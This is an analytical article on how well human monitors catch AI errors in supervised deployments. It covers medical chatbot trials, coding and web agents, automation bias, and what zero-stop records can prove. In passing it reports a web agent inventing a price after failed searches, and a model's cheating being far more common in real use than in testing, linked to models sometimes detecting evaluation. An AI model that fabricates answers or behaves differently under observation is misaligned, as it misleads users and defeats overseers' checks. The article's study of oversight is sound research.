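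Toyota's assembly lines have long had a graded system of this kind. A worker who sees a problem pulls a cord, which calls a team leader. The line stops only if they can't fix the problem before the car reaches the end of that work station. Because most pulls don't stop production, workers can pull the cord even for small problems.

*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) makes a general case for interventions that leave the system running. A user might change an input or a rule to see how the system reacts, then return to normal use. The paper also suggests that the system could end an intervention on its own if it might lead to danger. In a trial with live monitors that would be a mistake, because the software could overrule the person who is there to stop it.

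A monitor can use a mild fix instead of a stop only if the fix will work. For example, an extra line of advice will not help a patient who needs an ambulance and is no longer reading.

### Why monitors hold back

Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that to reduce risk, an overseer needs self-control and intentions that fit the role, as well as an understanding of the situation and control over the system. Self-control and intentions are easy to overlook in a protocol, but without them a monitor who sees the error clearly and has a working stop button may still prefer not to press it.

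One reason is that false stops and misses affect the monitor differently than they affect the patient. Everyone sees a false stop at once, and the monitor has to explain it to the patient and perhaps to a superior. A miss may never come to light, or only weeks later, when the patient's own doctor is dealing with it. If this makes a false stop feel five times as bad as it really is, a monitor who should weigh a miss 50 times as heavily as a false stop will weigh it only 10 times as heavily. In the table above, that cuts the share of harm caught from 62% to 31%, even if the monitor's attention never lapses.

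Trials can also put pressure on monitors not to stop a chat. Before the AMIE study, Brodeur and colleagues registered the number and type of chats stopped by monitors as one of the primary outcomes, and the study had to recruit until 100 patients had finished a chat. A doctor who stopped a chat would have spoiled a clean safety record and probably added to the work of recruitment. There is no sign that this influenced anyone in Boston, but the same pressure exists in any trial that measures safety by counting stops. A protocol can weaken it by treating a justified stop as a success for the monitoring and having someone outside the team decide which stops were justified.

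Unclear authority also makes it harder for monitors to step in. The European Union's data protection supervisor names poor set-up as a frequent reason why human oversight fails to prevent harm (EDPS, 2025). A junior doctor may have stopping authority on paper and still wonder whether to check with the investigator first. A road test leaves no time for that, and in a chat the patient may read the next message while the doctor checks. Monitors need to know beforehand what they will say to the patient after a stop, who takes over the patient's care and who may restart the system. Rehearsing a few stops before the first real user arrives would settle much of this and show whether the stop button works.

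### How people interrupt AI agents

The largest body of data on people stopping AI systems comes from software development, where programmers give tasks to coding agents and can interrupt them at any time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions, including use of the company's coding agent, Claude Code. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they switched on automatic approval.

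People who had used the agent for fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, on about 9% of turns (a turn is the agent's work between the user's instruction and its next stop), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users check each action beforehand, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. In the terms used for chatbot trials, they move from approval before sending to live monitoring. That is plausible, but there are other possible explanations. Users who have switched off approval prompts can no longer reject them, so some objections that used to count as rejections now count as interruptions.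 Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

An interruption is also weak evidence that the agent made an error. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases). In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. Very few trial monitors would stop a patient's chat for these kinds of reasons.

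*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides a check from outside the company, using almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users of Claude Code interrupted it in about 4.5% of turns. In about 46%, they let it finish, then objected or asked for a correction. Waiting made sense for these users because the median turn lasted about 20 seconds and a programmer can usually discard bad code.

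The two studies differ on how often the agent stops to ask for clarification. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked more often than people interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. Baumann and colleagues found that it asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. The developers in the second study had chosen to share their work and may not be typical, but people running a trial would be unwise to rely on an AI system to alert its monitor when it is in trouble.

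*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) describes people working with agents that use websites for them. Some people stopped the agent before it had done anything wrong, particularly to avoid mistakes they couldn't undo, and in tasks that earlier errors had already forced them to repeat. Stepping in early in these cases is consistent with the cost rule, because a miss does more harm when the mistake is permanent, and past errors suggest that new ones are more likely.

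#### Approving nearly everything

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company takes this as a sign that many people click without reading, which its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. The percentage alone doesn't prove this, because most requests are for routine commands, and even an ideal monitor would let about 95% of conversations through in the example with harm in 1 of 200. Better evidence is that most testers approved a dangerous command that the company had planted.

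The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting a task. A user reviews a plan once, and it concerns what they want, which they know better than anyone. Permission requests concern technical details and can arrive by the dozen or the hundred each day. Users probably rejected some sound plans as a matter of taste, so the gap doesn't measure care alone. It still suggests that monitors would do better with a few substantial decisions than with many small ones. For instance, a doctor might approve a chatbot's advice once, before the chatbot starts explaining it to the patient.

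In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing user approval with an automated check as the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans. The February figures therefore describe habits formed when user approval was the default.

#### Users and appointed monitors

A programmer interrupting a coding agent knows what the task was and will have to live with the result. An appointed monitor watches on behalf of somebody else, such as a patient, and may not know what that person wanted to ask or left out. Programmers can also run code to see if it works, which a doctor can't do with a diagnosis. Anthropic points out that being able to run the code makes software unusually easy to supervise, and that people may hand over control more slowly in fields where checking the output takes as much expertise as producing it.

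The programmer is also free to leave an agent working unwatched over lunch, because the project is their own. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its wider developer service are irreversible. A monitor who stops watching, however, leaves a patient alone with a system that nobody yet has reason to trust.

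## How often do monitors catch errors?

A trial's log shows only the errors that monitors caught. The main chatbot trials did little to find the ones they missed.

The tutoring trial is only an apparent exception. According to the appendix of *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, tutors looked for errors only while sorting the changed drafts by purpose. The trial team then divided the five errors found by all 3,617 drafts. The main text reports the resulting error rate, 0.1%, as the product of an audit of "the full corpus" of LearnLM's drafts.

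The 0.1% is a minimum, because it counts every approved draft as correct. Among the drafts that were reread, the rate was 0.5%. The approved drafts probably had a lower error rate than that, since a tutor had looked at each one and seen nothing to change, but nobody checked. The tutors appear to have caught all five errors only because the audit left out the approved drafts, where they could have missed some. Rereading all the approved drafts would have taken about 15 hours, at 20 seconds a message.

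In the Boston trial of AMIE, other doctors reread the conversations, but they rated AMIE rather than its monitors. They scored how well AMIE took a history, explained things and handled the patient's concerns. The most relevant item was patient welfare, where the lowest score meant AMIE had caused discomfort and put the patient's safety at risk. According to Brodeur and colleagues, 96 of the 98 conversations got the top score and none got a low one.

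This is some reassurance that the monitors missed nothing terrible. But no item covered whether the monitor should have stepped in, and the published scores are medians of three doctors' ratings, which would hide a danger that only one doctor noticed. The pause after the first ten patients came closer to testing the monitors, because hospital staff read the transcripts to check that the supervision was working. They left the protocol unchanged, but Brodeur and colleagues don't report how many errors the monitors missed, and ten conversations are too few to estimate how often monitors miss them.

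### Three ways to count missed errors

#### Seeded errors

Researchers can plant errors and count how many the monitors notice. Suppose each of Boston's seven doctors had watched five extra chats, in which an actor played the patient and the chatbot made one planted error. If the doctors had caught 28 of the 35 errors, their estimated sensitivity would have been 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 92%. That interval is wide but far better than no estimate, and obtaining it would have required about a third more sessions.

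Using actors as patients matters because a doctor monitoring AMIE reads each message at the same time as the patient, so an error planted in a real chat would reach a sick person. Planting errors is easier when a tutor approves messages before they go out, because the platform can add a faulty draft to the tutor's queue and block it if the tutor approves it.

Errors planted to test monitors have to resemble real ones, including omissions, which are harder to invent than false statements. They also have to be fairly rare. If 35 of 135 chats contained errors, a monitor would encounter an error in about one chat in four and soon come to expect them, so the test would measure something closer to their best performance than their usual one.

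#### Rereading a random sample

A second reader can also check a random sample of the interactions that the monitor let pass. Suppose someone had reread 300 of the 2,691 approved LearnLM drafts and found three errors. That would suggest about 27 errors in all the approved drafts. Adding the five errors the tutors caught gives 32, so the tutors' sensitivity would be 5/32, or 16%. Because the estimate rests on only three errors, the true figure could plausibly lie between 6% and 47%.

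The reader should be someone other than the original monitor, who is likely to repeat the same misjudgement. Ideally, the sample should also include some interactions in which the monitor stepped in, with the intervention hidden, so that the reader can't assume every interaction has already passed a check.

Small random samples often miss rare errors. If one conversation in 200 contains a dangerous mistake, a random sample of 100 conversations will include none about 60% of the time. A trial can find more of these mistakes by sampling more heavily from conversations where they are more likely, such as those about chest pain or medication, and then adjusting the totals to correct for the uneven sampling.

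#### Two monitors working separately

Comparing the errors that two monitors find gives an estimate of how many both missed, without anyone having to plant errors. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. They mark and release one catch, then check what share of the next catch is marked.

Suppose monitors A and B read the same conversations without seeing each other's notes. A flags 12 errors, B flags 10, and 6 are on both lists. A caught 6 of the 10 errors that B found, so A's sensitivity is about 60%. If A's 12 errors are 60% of the total, the total is

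12 × 10 / 6 = 20

A found 12 errors and B caught 6 of them, so B's sensitivity is about 50%. B also found 4 errors that A missed, for a total of 10. If those 10 are about half of all the errors, there were about 20. A and B together found 16, so they both missed an estimated four.

The method assumes that B is equally likely to notice an error whether or not A did. In practice, some errors are easy for everyone to notice and others are hard for everyone. For example, the chatbot might have made 40 errors: 20 false statements and 20 failures to ask an important question. If both monitors looked only for false statements, their lists would be the same as before, and the formula would still give a total of 20. But A would have caught 12 of 40 errors, a sensitivity of 30% instead of 60%.

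Monitors with the same training are especially likely to share blind spots, so a doctor and a pharmacist would make a better pair than two doctors from the same clinic. If monitors divide the work between them, their lists will hardly overlap and the estimated total will instead be too high. False alarms can also inflate the estimate, so someone has to confirm each flagged error first. The estimate is also unstable when the numbers are small. With five shared errors instead of six, the estimated total rises from 20 to 24.

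### What happens when researchers plant errors

#### Doctors checking drafts to patients

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested something close to approval before sending by asking 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore and Washington area to review 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four drafts contained a planted error. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them: a misspelt medicine name, outdated advice on Covid vaccination, a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and a reply that described a child's diabetic ketoacidosis (a life-threatening complication of diabetes) as a stomach bug.

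In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors missed an average of two-thirds of the four faulty drafts. Only one doctor corrected all four, and five noticed the problem with the child. Even so, 90% said they trusted the drafts, and 75% thought they were safe to use.

At least 65% of the doctors missed each error, but no more than 45% sent each faulty draft unedited. At least one doctor in five must therefore have edited each faulty draft and left the error in. A trial that treats edits as evidence of careful checking would have counted those edits as careful checks.

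All 20 doctors worked from AI drafts, so the results don't show how many would have missed the same dangers if they had written the replies themselves. In daily work, doctors may ignore a draft. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals in New York, who used 19.4% of the drafts offered to them. An unused bad draft does no harm, but the figure doesn't show whether the professionals were better at rejecting the bad ones.

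#### Doctors given faulty diagnostic advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% did. Half the doctors got recommendations without errors, and the other half got recommendations with serious, deliberate errors in three of the six cases. All 44 had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically.

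| | Advice without errors | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

These scores are averages over all six cases, but only three had faulty advice. If the errors did not lower scores in the other three, the drop in the affected cases was about twice as large, or 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the first-choice diagnosis.

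Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, explains only part of this drop, because the comparison group had good advice. A doctor who spotted and rejected a wrong recommendation still had to solve the case alone, and might well do worse than one who had been given the right answer. A third group without AI advice would have separated the harm of being misled from the loss of useful help.

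#### People supervising computer agents

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied people checking an AI agent that browses the web to carry out tasks. In one experiment, 12 employees of a large technology company judged whether the agent's finished answers were right. Six of the nine answers were wrong. The participants saw the agent's work in one of three forms:

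| What the participants saw | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% |
| Written explanation linked to evidence | 52% | 83% |
| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% |

The questions differed between the three displays, and each percentage is based on a few dozen judgements at most, so the ranking is uncertain. The participants' reasons are more informative. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had approached the task sensibly. A doctor could make the same mistake with a chatbot that asks good questions in a sensible order but leaves one out.

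Noticing a problem also didn't guarantee a correct result. In an earlier experiment, the agent had to compare the cost of aquarium passes for a family. After six failed attempts to find the child's price, it made one up. Three people noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, planted errors in the work of a coding agent. Thirty-six people each used the agent for six short programming tasks. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it failed an automatic check, and in two it passed the check but contained a defect. The instructions warned participants that the check covered only basic functions.

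Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a usable result. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Monitors' confidence ratings are therefore a poor substitute for measuring what they catch. The fix rate varied with the kind of error, from 8% in the hardest task to 75% in the easiest, so a single figure for a monitor's sensitivity can mislead.

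Unnoticed defects also reach the public. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes an agent from the app-building company Lovable that wrote an access check backwards, so that it blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. More than 170 applications went live with the flaw, and one exposed 18,697 user records.

The experiments that counted caught errors give broadly similar results:

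| Experiment | People checking | Share of items with a planted or known error | Share of those errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | 20 doctors | 22% | 33% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | 12 technology workers | 67% | 39% to 65% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers | 33% silent, 33% visible | 39% of the silent ones |

None of these people were watching a live conversation, so the percentages don't apply directly to chatbot trials. The experiments were probably easier in one respect, because errors were much more common in them than in the trials, where tutors and doctors found that well under 1% of messages contained a factual error or were worth hiding.

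### Why people miss errors

#### Long watches

In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed submarines towards the end of a watch. He had people look at a clock-like dial whose pointer moved one step a second. They had to press a key whenever it jumped two steps, which happened about 12 times every half hour. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half hour, 26% in the second, and slightly more than that for the rest of the two-hour session.

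People tend to detect fewer errors the longer they monitor, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. They may see less as they tire, but they may also become less willing to report what they see. Signal detection theory describes the first as a drop in sensitivity (*d′*) and the second as a higher threshold for reporting. The difference affects the remedy, because rest may restore attention but won't necessarily lower a threshold that is too high.

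The doctors in Boston probably watched too few chats for the decrement to matter much.

#### Rare targets

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to look for tools among the objects in simulated luggage scans. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the scans contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. When tools were rare, people gave up the search sooner and wanted more evidence before reporting one, although the tools were no harder to see.

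Some reduction in stops is reasonable when harm is rare, since even an ideal monitor would stop less often. But a baggage screener who has seen nothing dangerous for a month may gradually come to require more evidence before stopping a bag than the harm from a miss justifies.

Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff argued in 2007 that many of these misses were slips in responding. People had got into the habit of pressing "no" and realised a moment too late. When Fleck and Mitroff let them correct their last answer, most of the effect disappeared. Wolfe's group then allowed the same correction with more realistic luggage, but people still missed many of the rare targets. A doctor who can scroll back through a chat would avoid such slips but might still stop searching too early.

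#### Trust in the machine

In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed decades of research on automation and distinguished two kinds of mistake. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the machine didn't flag it. In an error of commission, a person follows the machine's wrong advice. The doctor who sent the reply about a stomach bug made both errors at once.

They concluded that both complacency and automation bias come largely from where people direct their attention, especially when they have other work to do. Both problems affect experts as well as beginners, and practice alone doesn't eliminate them. Working in a team doesn't reliably help either, which is another reason to keep two monitors apart.

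Monitors miss more errors when a machine is consistently good. In a 1993 flight-simulation experiment by Parasuraman and two colleagues, people caught about 82% of an automated system's failures when its reliability varied, but only about 33% when it stayed constant.

Chatbots pose an additional difficulty because the monitor usually learns about the patient through the chatbot's questions. If the chatbot never asks about blood thinners, the doctor monitoring it won't see an answer that shows the advice is wrong.

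Biro and colleagues, quoted in Medical Economics, suggested that a vigilance decrement may have contributed to their doctors' misses. That seems unlikely to be the main cause. The doctors reviewed only 18 drafts, and more than a fifth of these were faulty, so the task was short and errors were common. Misplaced trust or the difficulty of the cases explains the result better. A full-time monitor would face those problems as well as long shifts and rarer errors.

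### Which countermeasures work?

#### Training

General training in AI seems to offer limited protection, since the doctors in Qazi's first trial had all taken the 20-hour course and still did worse with faulty advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

Knowledge of the subject seems to help monitors catch errors more than experience with AI does. Dissanayake and colleagues found that beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the pattern suggests that knowledge of medicine or mathematics should matter more than chatbot experience when choosing monitors.

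#### Breaks and checks on attention

Mackworth's volunteers kept up their early performance when they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest. Breaks are easy to introduce, and Uber added them after the Tempe crash, but they don't keep monitors from trusting the machine too much.

A camera can show that a safety driver is looking down, but it can't show whether a doctor who looks at every line of a chat is thinking about it. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded participants' eye movements, pulse and breathing, and none of these measures reliably separated the tasks in which people fixed a silent defect from those in which they missed it.

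Time spent on a task was a better guide to whether participants fixed the defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks in which they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on those in which they didn't, and typed for a smaller share of that time. Some of the extra minutes must have gone into the repair, so slowing everyone down wouldn't necessarily produce the same improvement. Still, a trial could look for monitors who approve long messages within a second or two.

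#### Planted targets

Airport scanners insert pictures of weapons into images of real luggage, then show the screener whether each one was caught. This measures sensitivity and makes targets less rare. Wolfe's group found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and feedback helped people find rare ones afterwards.

The coding experiment suggests that the benefit may fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. Those 11 tasks came from six people, and the difference was barely statistically significant, so the experiment needs repeating. If the result is confirmed, a planted error once a month would do little to keep a monitor alert, though it could still measure their performance.

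The effect of feedback may last longer. The participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first three tasks. They then learned how their code had done, and fixed 51% afterwards, though their confidence barely changed. Everyone received the feedback, so practice could explain part of the improvement.

Each planted error also takes up a monitor's time, and monitors who feel tricked may start hunting for planted errors and neglect real problems. It helps to tell monitors in advance that errors will be planted, and to use the results to improve the system instead of disciplining people.

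#### Highlighting and explanations

Software can mark the outputs that most need attention. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two doctors trained in AI worked through six cases with optional advice from a newer version of ChatGPT, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light with an accuracy rating for each recommendation. The software produced each rating by averaging ratings from three other language models.

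The doctors with these aids scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the benefit could be substantial or slight. The trial tested both aids together, so it can't show which one helped. The traffic light could also do harm if all three models shared a blind spot and missed the same mistake, because a green light would then give the doctor a reason to stop checking.

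Explanations have helped less. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning didn't remove the effect. In their final experiment, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave 12 people a new display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It helped them find errors faster but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right.

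### Would expert monitors of short chats do better?

The doctors in Boston had several advantages over the people in these experiments. They watched one patient at a time, had no other task, and were personally responsible for the patient's safety. They could also form their own opinion while AMIE was still asking questions, before it suggested any diagnosis. A doctor who has already thought of a blood clot is more likely to notice if the chatbot misses it.

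People can be very good at checking a machine's work under the right conditions. *For the record*, a review of speech software in healthcare, cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in automatically transcribed notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But errors in those notes were common, so reviewers had good reason to look for them, and a wrong word is often visible on the page. The paper also warns that omissions may be especially hard to spot.

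The doctors in Biro's experiment missed errors even though the task was short and they were answering the kind of message they answer at work. Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe (2013) inserted 50 mammograms with cancer into the normal workload of a breast-screening clinic, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of them, compared with 12% when radiologists read the same images in a laboratory set in which half showed cancer.

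The mammography experiment is also a good model for a chatbot trial, because the radiologists saw the planted cases during their ordinary work. A clinic could mix a few actors into a monitor's schedule and plant errors in only some of their chats. That would show whether a doctor watching one patient catches more errors than one reviewing a queue of drafts.

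## Does a trial with no stops show that the system is safe?

A trial with no stops is good evidence that the system does not often make errors its monitors would recognise as dangerous. It is weak evidence about rare errors, and weaker still about errors that monitors tend to miss.

### What a count of zero allows

If every chat has the same chance *p* of ending in a safety stop, the chance that *n* chats all pass without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A run of 100 chats without a stop would be almost impossible (0.003%) if *p* were 10%, but it would happen 37% of the time if *p* were 1%, so such a run can't rule out a rate of 1%.

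By convention, researchers rule out any rate that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate left is the upper 95% bound:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For more than about 30 chats, this upper bound is close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 100 chats with no safety stops, the bound is about 3%. A clinic that used AMIE with 10,000 patients a year could therefore have nearly 300 safety stops a year and still be consistent with the Boston result.

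Surgeons faced the same problem when keyhole surgery spread. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to published series of appendix and gallbladder operations. None of the series reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper bounds on the rate of such injuries still ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, and Eypasch called it premature or even irresponsible to recommend a technique based on one such series. The upper bound is the highest rate consistent with the data, so a small series can give a high bound even if the procedure is safe.

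The same applies to any subgroup within a trial. About 38 of the Boston patients were 50 or older, so the bound for that age group is 7.6%. Each of the two versions of AMIE had about 50 chats, so the bound for each version is 5.8%.

The formula also assumes that the chats are independent. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* adjusts for observations that come in groups, such as cows from the same herd, by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*b* − 1)ρ, where *b* is the size of each group and ρ measures how alike its members are. Each Boston doctor watched about 14 chats. If ρ were 0.05, the 100 chats would count as about 60 independent ones, and the bound would rise to nearly 5%. ρ is probably higher for messages within one conversation, so counting messages can make a trial seem much larger than it is.

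### Allowing for missed errors

The 3% is a bound on stops, but a hospital wants to know about dangerous errors. If a monitor catches a share *s* of these errors, stops occur at a rate of *s* × *p*, so the bound has to be divided by *s*:

upper bound on dangerous errors = (1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)) / *s*

| Monitor's sensitivity | Upper bound after 100 clean chats | Clean chats needed to show a rate below 1 in 100 | Clean chats needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
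|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.0% | 300 | 3,000 |
| 80% | 3.7% | 370 | 3,700 |
| 50% | 5.9% | 600 | 6,000 |
| 33% | 8.9% | 900 | 9,000 |

The last row uses the share of planted errors that Biro's doctors caught when checking drafts. Boston's monitors may have done much better, but nobody measured their sensitivity, so we don't know which row applies. At the trial's pace of 100 chats in about seven months, 3,000 chats would take more than 17 years. A single stop would raise the number of chats needed from 3,000 to about 4,700, even with a perfect monitor.

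Veterinary scientists have worked on this problem for four decades, because countries that trade cattle need to show that their herds are free of certain infections. In a review of the methods, Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) describe the task as "quantifying the evidence of absence from the absence of evidence". Investigators assume that the infection is present at some chosen level, then work out how likely their tests would be to miss it.

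An AI trial could do the same. Suppose dangerous errors in 2% of chats would be unacceptable, and monitors catch half of them. A system with that error rate would still have a 37% chance of completing a 100-chat trial without a stop. On those assumptions, the Boston trial would have been too small to show that AMIE met the standard.

Improving detection can cost less than enrolling more patients. If a second monitor worked independently and also caught half of the errors, the two would together catch 75%, and the bound after 100 chats without a stop would fall from 5.9% to 3.9%. With only one monitor, the trial would need 150 such chats to reach about the same bound.

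### Who took part

The bound applies only to patients like those in the trial, and AMIE's trial excluded emergencies, known pregnancies and mental health complaints. If AMIE made a dangerous error with 1% of eligible patients and 20% of excluded ones, the overall rate would be 2.9% in a service where one patient in ten had an excluded problem. That is almost three times the 1% that even a perfectly accurate trial would have found.

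Meletis and colleagues point out that investigators can learn more by testing the animals most likely to be infected. The Boston team did the opposite to protect patients, so the absence of stops is weaker evidence that the system is safe. Brodeur and colleagues still conclude that conversational AI can be safe for people with most urgent care complaints.

### Behaviour under observation

The Boston patients may have challenged AMIE less because they knew a doctor was reading along. On the other hand, someone who would tell a chatbot about heavy drinking might not mention it with a doctor watching, which would leave AMIE with less information. Unwatched chats could therefore be riskier or safer than watched ones, and a trial in which doctors watch every chat cannot show which.

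Language models can also behave differently in a trial because they sometimes infer that they are being evaluated (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). The team, at OpenAI, tried to avoid this by having new models continue real conversations from earlier ones. Most of the predicted rates were reasonably close, but one kind of cheating was 21 times as common in real use as predicted (35.2 cases per 100,000 instead of 1.7). The main cause seems to have been differences between the simulated and real settings, not the model recognising the test. There is no sign that AMIE recognised its trial, but the example shows how much a rate can change with the setting.

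### Help that didn't count as a stop

Boston's monitors made three remarks to patients that did not count as stops, two of them about possible emergencies. If an independent panel had classed one of those two as a safety stop, the upper bound on the stop rate would have been 4.7% instead of 3%. If it had classed both as safety stops, the upper bound would have been 6.2%.

Excluding a patient partway through a chat didn't count as a stop either. In an unsupervised service, the patient with a mental health problem could have kept discussing it with a chatbot that nobody had tested on psychiatric complaints.

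The doctor talked with the patient after every chat, and this was the largest form of help that the number of stops does not reflect. Patients who finished a chat also had an appointment within days, so they did not have to rely on AMIE alone.

### The chatbot and its monitor together

A supervised trial tests the system and its monitor together. If the system makes dangerous errors at a rate *p* and the monitor catches a share *s* of them in time, users face a risk of *p* × (1 − *s*) with the monitor and *p* without it.

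It therefore matters whether a clean record means no stops or no harm. The next table gives the highest rate of dangerous errors by the chatbot alone that is consistent with each kind of record. It assumes that caught errors cause no harm and that every missed error causes recorded harm.

| Monitor's sensitivity | No stops in 100 chats | No harm in 100 chats |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| 80% | 3.7% | 15% |
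| 90% | 3.3% | 30% |

When a monitor is better at catching errors, a trial with no stops is stronger evidence that the chatbot is safe, because errors would have led to stops. But a trial with no harm is weaker evidence about the chatbot itself, because the monitor would have prevented most harm. A developer can therefore rely on the harm record if they plan to keep the monitor, but not if they plan to remove it.

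Having no stops and no recorded harm is stronger evidence of safety than having only one of the two. But many errors that monitors miss cause no harm that anyone records, so even both together don't prove that there were no errors.

### From "zero stops" to "zero incidents"

The abstract of the Boston paper reports that the monitors "did not need to intervene to stop any consultations" under the written criteria. Later, Brodeur and colleagues make the stronger claim that the study establishes that this use of AI is "safe and feasible". Their conclusion again places the result in the context of real-time human oversight.

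In Google's announcement, Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam wrote that the zero stops provided "evidence for the conversational safety of AMIE". That is fair if "evidence" means some evidence. They also described the supervised deployment as safe, which is closer to what the trial tested, and noted that the trial had no control group.

Other writers changed the claim by rewording it. The blogger Satish K C (2026) wrote that AMIE had "triggered zero safety interventions", although monitors had spoken up three times. A small website ran the headline *Google's Diagnostic AI Passes First Real-World Clinical Test With Zero Safety Incidents*, but the trial counted stops by monitors, and an incident can happen without a monitor noticing it. The article itself mentioned the three remarks and several limits of the study, so the headline made a stronger claim than the article supported. Two minor sites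 can't show how the public understood the result, but they do show how easily rewording can change its meaning.

AI developers' own safety reports can omit important details too. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined published results of zero or nearly zero from several developers. Some didn't include the number of attempts, which is needed to calculate a bound. The audit deliberately looked for zeros, so it doesn't show how often developers leave this number out.

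#### Patients' attitudes after a watched chat

Patients in Boston filled in a questionnaire about their attitudes to AI before the chat, after it and after their appointment. Their attitudes became more positive after the chat and stayed that way. Google summarised this as an increase in patients' trust in AI.

But patients filled in the second questionnaire only after the monitoring doctor had spoken to them and corrected any errors, so their answers reflect both the chat with AMIE and the conversation with the doctor. The questionnaire asked about AI in general, so some patients may have extended their good impression to chatbots that no doctor monitors. The trial didn't follow up on this, and it had no comparison group of patients who chatted without a monitor.

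Fewer than half of the patients thought that AMIE seemed honest and trustworthy or would keep their information confidential, though most would have been happy to use it again.

### Does a monitor make people too trusting?

People tend to accept AI more readily when a human is involved. According to In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, a review of the psychological research, this may be because they expect the human to catch errors, consider their individual circumstances, explain a decision or take responsibility for it. Even a symbolic human role can make the technology feel more familiar. The danger is that trust rises even when the human can't do any of these things.

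An experiment described in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) found that keeping a human in the loop made people more willing to use automated decisions but made those decisions less accurate. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues found that 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany were as likely to follow advice from a discriminatory AI as from a fair one. Applicants would therefore have had little reason to be reassured by the presence of a human.

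These studies cover decisions such as hiring and lending, where a person usually sees a recommendation and then decides. A doctor who watches one patient's chat has more time and a clearer duty than those decision-makers. The evidence is also stronger on comfort and uptake than on carelessness. It doesn't show that patients in watched trials later take more risks with unwatched chatbots, though that would be worth testing.

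Regulators, like patients, can be falsely reassured if they count the presence of an overseer as protection without checking what the overseer catches. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, notes that European law expects human overseers both to make AI safer and to build trust in it, yet research suggests that overseers are often unreliable. Some lack competence, and others have harmful incentives.

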